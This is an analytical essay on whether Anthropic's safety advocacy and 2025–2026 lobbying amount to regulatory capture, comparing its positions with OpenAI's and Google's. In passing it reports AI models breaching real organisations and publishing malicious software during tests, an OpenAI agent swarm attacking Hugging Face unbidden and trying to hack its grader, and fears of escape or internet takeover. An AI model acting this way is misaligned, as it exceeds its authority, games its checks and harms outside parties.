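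The old policy did, however, make Anthropic spend money and effort on safety. To meet the level 3 standard, it developed programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also publishes a log of every revision, which lets critics compare the dates. The record supports a suspicion that Anthropic becomes more flexible as a commitment gets closer to requiring a sacrifice, but it does not show that the company's leaders never meant to keep the commitments.

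### The breaches of 2026

Anthropic's precautions also failed in a more ordinary way, through misconfigured cybersecurity tests. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during such tests, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package created by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The model had put it on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

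These were failures of containment, which a cautious developer ought to be good at. They also support Anthropic's warnings, since a configuration error would matter much less if the model couldn't hack.

In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. None of the pausing commitments in version 3.0 clearly required this, so Anthropic showed it would stop some work voluntarily. But the pause was short and partial, and it followed an embarrassment that any company would have wanted to fix, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant losing its place among the leading AI developers.

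### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and explained why on X. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years and thought the companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026).

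Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also addressed the suspicion that such talk is advertising. He wrote that people building AI truly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press than in private.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Anthropic went public that November, so he probably gave up a considerable sum and is unlikely to have been trying to raise the company's value. He could still be wrong about the danger, and his account of what executives say in private is one person's report.

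Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem. Coxon was talking about a shorter period, the four years or so to the end of the decade.

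Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. His title states the moral objection bluntly. If a company's own safety researcher thinks its industry has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, it is hard to see who gave the company permission to continue. Anthropic again answers that others would build the technology anyway. That could justify Hubinger's safety work there, but it doesn't give the public any say in the risk.

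The two men's statements are mainly evidence against the claim that Anthropic deliberately exaggerates AI's dangers to influence regulation. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's leaders understate their fears in public. A company that wanted to sell Claude to banks would also be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build. But people who fear AI are more likely to join Anthropic, so their sincere agreement is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

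### Two accusations of bad faith

Sacks and the safety advocates both think Anthropic's stated principles hide its real priorities, but they expect it to ask for different laws. If Sacks is right, Anthropic would exaggerate the danger to get strict rules that burden its competitors. The advocates' charge implies instead that it would resist any rule that would slow it down and play down the dangers of its own work.

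Both can be right about a law that requires only what Anthropic already does. SB 53 is fairly close to such a law, since it costs Anthropic almost nothing and does little to prevent a catastrophe. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said the principles behind policies like its own had helped inform early AI laws, and it named SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the results it had hoped for. Anthropic was acknowledging influence on these laws, but not a wish to hurt competitors.

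Both criticisms could also be right about different subjects or different years. Anthropic might exaggerate what terrorists could do with another developer's open-weight model while understating the danger of using Claude to build Claude's successor. Or it might have been sincere in 2023 and mostly commercially motivated by 2026.

Sacks and the advocates can't both be right about the same demand, because a bill can't be too strict for the public good, as Sacks would say, and also too weak for it, unless it is strict about the wrong things. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 asked for less enforcement before any harm occurred, which fits the advocates' account much better than his. The two sides also can't both be right about whether the company overstates the danger of superintelligence, and Coxon and Hubinger support the advocates on that question.

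Both sides can find support in the rewrite. Anthropic weakened its promise about its own conduct while recommending that third parties, perhaps under national regulation, decide whether frontier developers' arguments for safety are good enough. In 2024 it had asked California to drop plans for a regulator with far less power. Sacks could fairly call the new recommendation a step toward licensing, which would favour companies with large safety teams. But Anthropic also wrote that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs, and any such judgment would apply to its own models first. A sincere company that feared losing a race would make the same request, because binding everyone is the usual remedy for a collective action problem.

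Safety advocates don't want Anthropic to ask for less regulation. When the company's draft federal bill leaked in the autumn of 2026, Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that its terms were too weak and that its limits on the government's power to block a model looked like a choice to put business first.

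## Anthropic's 2026 proposals for federal law and slower development

In June 2025 Amodei asked Congress for little more than a duty to publish safety plans and test results. By 30 November 2026 he wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model. Between those dates, Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 and an essay on slowing down in September, and a draft bill it had written leaked in October. Anthropic asked for less in the draft than in the framework before it or the essay after it, and the draft was the document it was showing to legislators in private.

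### The June framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the law he wanted them to pass, which it calls the Advanced AI Framework.

Frontier developers would publish a safety framework and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. California and New York law already required this, but Anthropic wanted to add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, developers would have to issue a risk report at least every six months and tell a federal agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating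 and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. The government could block risky models.

Most of this would have required little change from Anthropic, since its own policy already called for a risk report every three to six months. Assigned evaluators were the exception, because Anthropic could no longer have chosen who checked its work.

The framework would let federal law override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Anthropic said that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate."

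### The September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

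Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. That period ends in September 2027. His warning is at least as alarming as the remarks Sacks objected to in 2025, although Amodei was extrapolating from an attack that had happened.

He did not want to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

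Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, like the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He wrote that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains that this support could mean limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements.

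### The leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, an Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the bill would give the federal government the power to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could use this power only by persuading a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The risk would have to reach SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

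*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators on any question. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could not later set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

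The draft would override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as would the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was. Thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI were asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards. The draft might have prevented a court from granting that order.

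Mowshowitz made the harshest accusation about Anthropic's motive in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, published on thezvi. He thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. He also objected to Anthropic offering an override of state laws in the last months of a Republican Congress, when the next Congress was likely to accept stronger rules.

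Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, checked the draft against the June framework's condition for overriding state law. He noted that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in some places, weaker than existing state laws. By Anthropic's own standard, it should not have overridden those laws. He also asked how anyone could still think the June ideas were sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

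Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying no other frontier developer had proposed as much. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on letting officials write new rules. But he thought that even someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, because the administration had restricted exports of two of the company's models in June. Hashim, who mostly condemned the draft, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

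### Cimino's answer

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He described the draft as a translation of the June framework that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language.

He conceded the most on state laws, saying Anthropic would rewrite that part to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces. It also wanted protection against abuse of the power, but he said the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

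Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also argued that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. If speed is the aim, the workplace comparison supports his position more than the draft's.

Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion by saying they were copied from California's, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below both. By his account, the draft would have required OpenAI to report the attack, because a model had broken out and entered outside systems, but the draft probably wouldn't have let the government block the model.

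An essay can be written for the public, so the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic would settle for. The draft looks more like capture through weak rules than the scheme Sacks describes. It created no licence and gave the regulator almost no power to make rules, and none of the terms Stanciuc and Hashim describe singles out open-weight models. If Congress had passed it, critics could have pointed out that Anthropic wrote the text and that it blocked stronger state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta would also have benefited.

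### Part 2 of the essay

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stronger law. He still thought pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted Congress to adopt five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in some detail:

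- Risk assessment: Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
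- Embedded evaluators: Every frontier company would have to accept them.
- A waiting period: For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing: The government could block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and leaves the levels to a qualified agency.

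Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule slows development most when AI speeds it up most, which is the situation he fears. For example, suppose a new model's successor would take 180 days to develop without the new model's help. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the work takes 90 days with no wait and 135 days with a 90-day wait. If it makes research ten times as fast, the work takes 18 days with no wait and 99 days with the same wait. A developer could weaken the rule by labelling ordinary research as safety work.

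This table compares Part 2 with the leaked draft.

| | Draft bill, October | Part 2, November |
|---|---|---|
| When developers assess risk | They test the most powerful models and publish the findings | Also when they start training or internal use |
| Who evaluates | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators |
| Who decides to block a model | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The government, through an administrative process |
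| Grounds for blocking | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capability |
| Automated AI research | Some rules on its risks | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Federal law overrides several kinds | States may go further in most areas |
| Liability for harm | State common law continues to apply | Ordinary liability continues, and compliance is no defence |

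The two documents differ most on state laws and on the power to block a model. Anthropic may have listened to its critics. The Democrats also won Congress between the leak and the essay, which made a strong federal law more plausible. Cimino had said that Anthropic wanted more than the draft contained, so the November position may not be a complete reversal. The next bill the company gives to legislators will be better evidence than the essay of whether its position has changed.

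According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the White House accord but wanted binding rules, because one company that abandoned its voluntary promises could endanger the public.

Some critics wanted a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill for such a ban.

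Mowshowitz liked the essay much more than the draft but doubted that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He pointed out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, that Anthropic itself had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its RSP as a separate document. An assessment written mainly for a regulator may reveal little about how a company makes decisions.

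### What Anthropic did by itself

Amodei also announced some voluntary steps, which he called experiments rather than permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it in research on making future models more capable. In the example above, where the new model doubles the speed of research, the pause would delay that research by about a week.

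Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

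Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that general releases of new frontier models were also on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. It also noted that Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The prospectus makes it more likely that the delay was real, since false statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. But it also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a demonstration of his principles.

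Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors thought the delay would be profitable.

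A few weeks earlier, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had reported on Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even with a complete six-week stop, Anthropic would improve its models much faster over the year than it had in the previous one.

### A cartel and a licence

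Sacks has called what Anthropic wants a "cartel" and a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences. Both labels fit Amodei's 2026 essays better than they fit anything Anthropic had asked for in 2025.

Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly restrict competition and hurt their customers, even if prices stay the same. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as a plan for the leading companies to keep their positions while spending less to defend them.

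Amodei can reply that this is the collective action problem again, and that no company will be cautious until its position is safe. Part 2 also depends less on agreements between companies, because Congress would set the rules and an agency would apply them. An antitrust exemption that only let companies share information about security flaws would do little harm to competition, but one that also let them agree on release dates could do a lot.

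Part 2 would come close to requiring a licence, because an agency could stop a company from training a model until its safeguards improved. But unlike a licence applicant, who must wait for approval, a company could apparently proceed unless the government stepped in, at least until its model reached one of the set capability levels.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argued that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that laboratories with large legal teams would end up writing the rules meant for them and then keep others out. His first point is strong, and Anthropic's experience in June supports it. His second is a prediction about how Congress would write the law.

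It's unclear which competitors the rules would hurt. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeats a joke that the first essay should have been titled "We Must Regulate My Competition". Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google's next model is the most capable, a 90-day wait will slow Google most and help Anthropic catch up. If Anthropic's next model is the most capable, the wait will use up much of Anthropic's lead. METR's estimate suggests that the rules could slow Anthropic considerably.

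Part 2's position on liability is the hardest to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wrote that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would ask for immunity from liability when it followed them.

### Are the evaluators independent?

A column on Hot Air, a conservative site, claimed that the regulation would depend on institutions "directly controlled" by Anthropic, its investors, its founders and people close to them. The column described AI safety as a web of shared funding and friendships.

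Control would mean something like the power to dismiss an evaluator's staff or suppress its findings. A shared donor, a marriage or a previous job can create bias without giving anyone that power. The claim of control is therefore much stronger than the claim that the field is closely connected, and Hot Air's evidence of connections doesn't prove control.

Even so, the overlap could be a serious problem. An evaluator might take no money from Anthropic and still depend on a donor who owns Anthropic shares. The June framework required evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, but a law that covered only direct payments would miss this kind of tie. Congress could require evaluators to disclose their donors, and their staff to disclose any shares they own in AI companies and any close relatives who work at them.

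Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. This is weak evidence of METR's independence, because the finding may also have pleased investors. A better test would be whether METR treats similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI the same way.

Limited access may hinder evaluators more than bias does. The September plan would let them enter company offices and systems and publish their findings, subject to some limits on confidential material. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the laboratories were not giving evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

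### What a new competitor would owe

Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, though he proposes no figures for the capability levels. The law would probably not cover startups that build products on somebody else's model. But a startup that trains its own frontier model could face every duty on the list from its first large training run, unless Congress exempted companies with little revenue, as California did for most of the duties in SB 53.

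Such a startup could probably afford the audit fees, but a delay might cost far more. If it rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and had to wait 30 days for a licensed evaluator before training, the idle chips would cost $144 million. Anthropic could use its chips to serve customers while it waited. A shortage of licensed evaluators could therefore keep newcomers out even if each audit was cheap. A legal deadline for the tests would remove much of this advantage.

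Part 2 poses a greater risk to developers of open-weight models than the leaked draft does. The draft would let the government block a model only if a court found a risk of imminent catastrophe. Part 2's pacing principle would require better safeguards for a model above a certain level of capability, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. If the agency required safeguards that users could not remove, an American company might be unable to release an open-weight model above that level.

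Amodei has denied lobbying for a ban on open-weight models, and the pacing principle is not a ban. But it could work like one above whatever level the agency chose, and Anthropic would face fewer cheap American substitutes for Claude. American law could not stop Moonshot from training the next Kimi in China, so the heaviest burden would fall on American open-weight developers. Anthropic could answer the suspicion of self-interest by saying what safety evidence would be enough to release a powerful open-weight model.

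## Why Anthropic was accused more than OpenAI or Google

OpenAI asked Congress for strict regulation before Anthropic did. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* also records him proposing that models pass safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and that independent experts audit the results. His written testimony for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was less definite, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models. When Amodei testified that July, he asked for compulsory tests but not for a licence.

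Sacks's October 2025 post accused only Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google were both larger. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) lists both among the companies that spent millions on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025.

In 2023 Anthropic was one target among several. That September, Fortune (2023) reported warnings about regulatory capture from two venture investors, Bill Gurley and Marc Andreessen. The following month LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together. In December Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said that raising fears about open-source AI was "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach", and compared it to Microsoft's old campaigns against free software. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) explains that IBM and Meta had just founded an alliance to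 promote open AI development. Both companies therefore had products of their own to defend.

Altman later changed his mind. In January 2025 OpenAI suggested that the federal government evaluate the models of companies that volunteered, and in return exempt those companies from state rules on the same risks (Sherry, *OpenAI Details How It Would Like AI to Be Regulated*). In May, after control of the Senate had changed parties, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned "more about how the world works".

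### Where the four companies stood

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. GovTech describes Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's most vocal opponents. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that neither opposed it publicly and that the resistance came from trade groups. The second account fits the companies' statements better. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta called the signed law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased". But a company can oppose a bill through its trade group without doing so in its own name.

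OpenAI mainly wanted uniform rules. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). PYMNTS saw this as a new tactic after the moratorium failed, since OpenAI had long wanted federal rules to override state rules. Meta also warned about a patchwork of state laws, according to the United States Studies Centre.

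| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Endorsed it before the final vote | No endorsement; mild praise after signing | No endorsement | No endorsement; mild praise after signing |
| State laws and the moratorium | Opposed the moratorium; prefers a strong federal law | Wanted federal rules to override state ones; backed four California bills in September 2026 | Prefers one national system | Warned against a patchwork |
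| Chip exports to China | Campaigned for tighter controls | No comparable campaign | No comparable campaign | No comparable campaign |
| Federal testing | Compulsory, with power to block models | For licensing in 2023; against required approval in 2025 and June 2026; for compulsory rules from September 2026 | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Stayed out of the voluntary reviews |
| Trump administration | Absent from a White House dinner in September 2025; on a Pentagon blacklist in 2026 | At the dinner; won a Pentagon deal as Anthropic lost its own | At the dinner | At the dinner |

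In October 2025 Anthropic differed from OpenAI and Google on state laws, chips and relations with the White House, so a comparison from that month can't show which difference drew the accusation.

### SB 53, hiring and the White House

Anthropic's general support for binding rules fits the dates of the accusations better than its endorsement of SB 53 does. Anthropic backed the bill in September 2025, and five weeks later Sacks blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation. But he had already accused it of sensationalism in May, before the endorsement, so SB 53 can't be the whole explanation.

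Hiring also played some part. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal profile whose sources said Sacks took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden administration officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda. In a critical column in the Blaze, Wilcox (2026) names two former Biden officials at the company, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Chhabra's case is more relevant to policy because he later argued for chip controls before the Senate.

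Amodei answered in October 2025 that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic chose people for "expertise, integrity, and competence". He gave no numbers, so his answer doesn't show whether Anthropic leaned further toward Democrats than its competitors. But hiring a former Democratic official did not by itself make a company a target, since Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had served in Bill Clinton's White House.

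Amodei's politics were harder for the administration to overlook. Before the 2024 election he called Trump a "feudal warlord", according to the profile. He also missed the dinner Trump gave for technology executives in September 2025. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* lists the heads of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the guests. His absence is weaker evidence than the insult, because Musk and Jensen Huang were absent too, and Huang had White House support for his chip lobbying that autumn.

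### The donors

Accusers also point to Anthropic's early investors. Bass (2026) made the strongest version of this charge in September 2026, writing on X that Anthropic had built a "regulatory capture machine". By his account, Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where their value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. Good Ventures funds AI safety groups, so when Anthropic prospers, there is more money for warnings about AI and for the evaluators who would police it.

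Part of this is true. Open Philanthropy, which directed much of Moskovitz's giving, acknowledged in 2025 that it funded work on AI risk. The personal ties are also close. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic.

But Bass goes much further and says that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, is "on Anthropic's payroll". He describes a foundation that owns Anthropic shares and supports organisations that fund METR. That is a possible conflict of interest, but Anthropic isn't paying anyone in this arrangement. Bass gives no amount or date for any grant that reached METR, though foundations list their grants in public tax filings. Even a $7.7 billion stake was only about 0.8% of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation, far too little to control the company.

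Another accuser, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, wrongly wrote in a Townhall column that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led it, as Wilcox correctly says. Erickson disclosed that Claude had written nearly all of the column. He also wrote that Moskovitz had spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". That figure would need a breakdown, because it could include grants for technical research, which are not lobbying.

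Funding a group is also different from directing it. Wilcox notes that Moskovitz helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms, but he gives no example of a donor choosing or changing a story.

Erickson's main example is Jacob Coxon's resignation. He says that the first three accounts to spread it belonged to people whose groups received money through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Coxon was accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, two months before it sold shares to the public. That would be an odd message for groups working for Anthropic to promote. Erickson could reply that alarm leads to the regulation Anthropic wants. But then both praise and condemnation of the company would count as evidence of the plot, and nothing could count against it.

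The ties also set Anthropic apart less clearly than the accusers suggest. Open Philanthropy's grant records list $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of that arrangement. The board seat gave the donor a formal say in the company, and no one has shown that Moskovitz has that much say at Anthropic. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind.

### Open models and frightening language

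Commercial rivalry explains some of the accusers' motives well. Anthropic sells closed models, while Meta and IBM promoted open ones. In July 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of treating Chinese open models as tainted by stolen technology. He said it would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that the American startups Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

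Investment might explain why Anthropic was singled out. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026), so the firm would lose money if the charge damaged OpenAI, but not if it damaged Anthropic. Rivalry over openness doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed.

Anthropic's language gave its critics plenty to quote. Jack Clark's phrase "mysterious creature" prompted the October post, and a dispute over the wording of an incident-reporting rule would have drawn far less attention. But OpenAI's leaders could also sound frightening when they asked for regulation. In 2023, Altman told the Senate about models that might copy themselves and escape.

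### When OpenAI and Google asked for rules again

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Google's leaders moved toward Anthropic's position but kept their own donors, staff and relations with Trump. The response to them therefore helps show whether Anthropic was accused more because of its position or because of its donors, staff and relations with Trump.

Hassabis went first, proposing in July an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government and modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Axios reported that Altman and Musk praised the idea, and that critics feared certification by such a body would entrench the largest companies. In August Sacks attacked the proposal as a "DMV for AI" that would become "pure regulatory capture". He blamed both Amodei and Hassabis, saying "Dario's behind it, Demis is behind it" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic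 Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

OpenAI took longer to call for compulsory rules. In June, Altman was still lobbying Congress not to require approval of new models (Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, 2026). On 9 September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for national rules that would require measures including independent assessment of frontier models and reports of serious incidents. It also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against (The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI*). Days later, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

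Sacks accused both Anthropic and OpenAI in a post on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, which said that Amodei and Altman had a "duopoly" at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they didn't slow down without new rules, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

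His challenge is partly fair, since either company can delay its own model without a law, as Anthropic did that November. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two of them to agree not to build it. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product creates the antitrust problem he told them to stop raising.

The charge arguably fits OpenAI better than Anthropic when it comes to small competitors. OpenAI wanted rules based on a model's capabilities rather than the company's size, so they would cover a startup with a very capable model. Anthropic had supported a revenue exemption in California. OpenAI did say that the rules should cover only a handful of companies and should not restrict open models, but it still faced the charge.

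Support for binding rules therefore best explains whom Sacks and his allies accuse. Altman was accused in 2023, when he wanted licensing. Sacks's October 2025 post didn't mention him after he had turned against prior approval, but he was accused again within days of asking for compulsory rules. Hassabis's case also fits this explanation. Altman's place at Trump's dinner didn't protect him, and neither man had hired Anthropic's staff. Anthropic has also asked for rules more consistently than OpenAI, which gave its critics more occasions to attack it.

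Support for rules doesn't fully explain the difference, however. Musk praised Hassabis's plan, and Sacks's quoted attack on it doesn't mention Hassabis. Politics probably determines how much a company suffers for holding an unpopular position, and Amodei had insulted the president. Still, good relations with the administration didn't spare OpenAI from scrutiny. OpenAI gave the government its Astra model for a voluntary review. "But we of course did it," Altman said of the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). By then the administration had already intervened over the release of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6.

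Some critics accused OpenAI of regulatory capture for requesting rules, and people who wanted more regulation accused it of the same for opposing them. In April 2026 Nemitz called OpenAI's record "regulatory capture" because it had fought SB 1047 and helped to weaken European rules while publicly proposing audits.

In October, a month after Sacks had accused OpenAI and Anthropic together, Altman drew a contrast with Anthropic in terms that Sacks might have used. He told Politico that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, and he rejected the view that one laboratory in San Francisco should control the technology and hand out the benefits. Anthropic replied that its proposals cover only frontier models, and Amodei said they would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, according to Ekonomist's *OpenAI CEO’su Sam Altman*.

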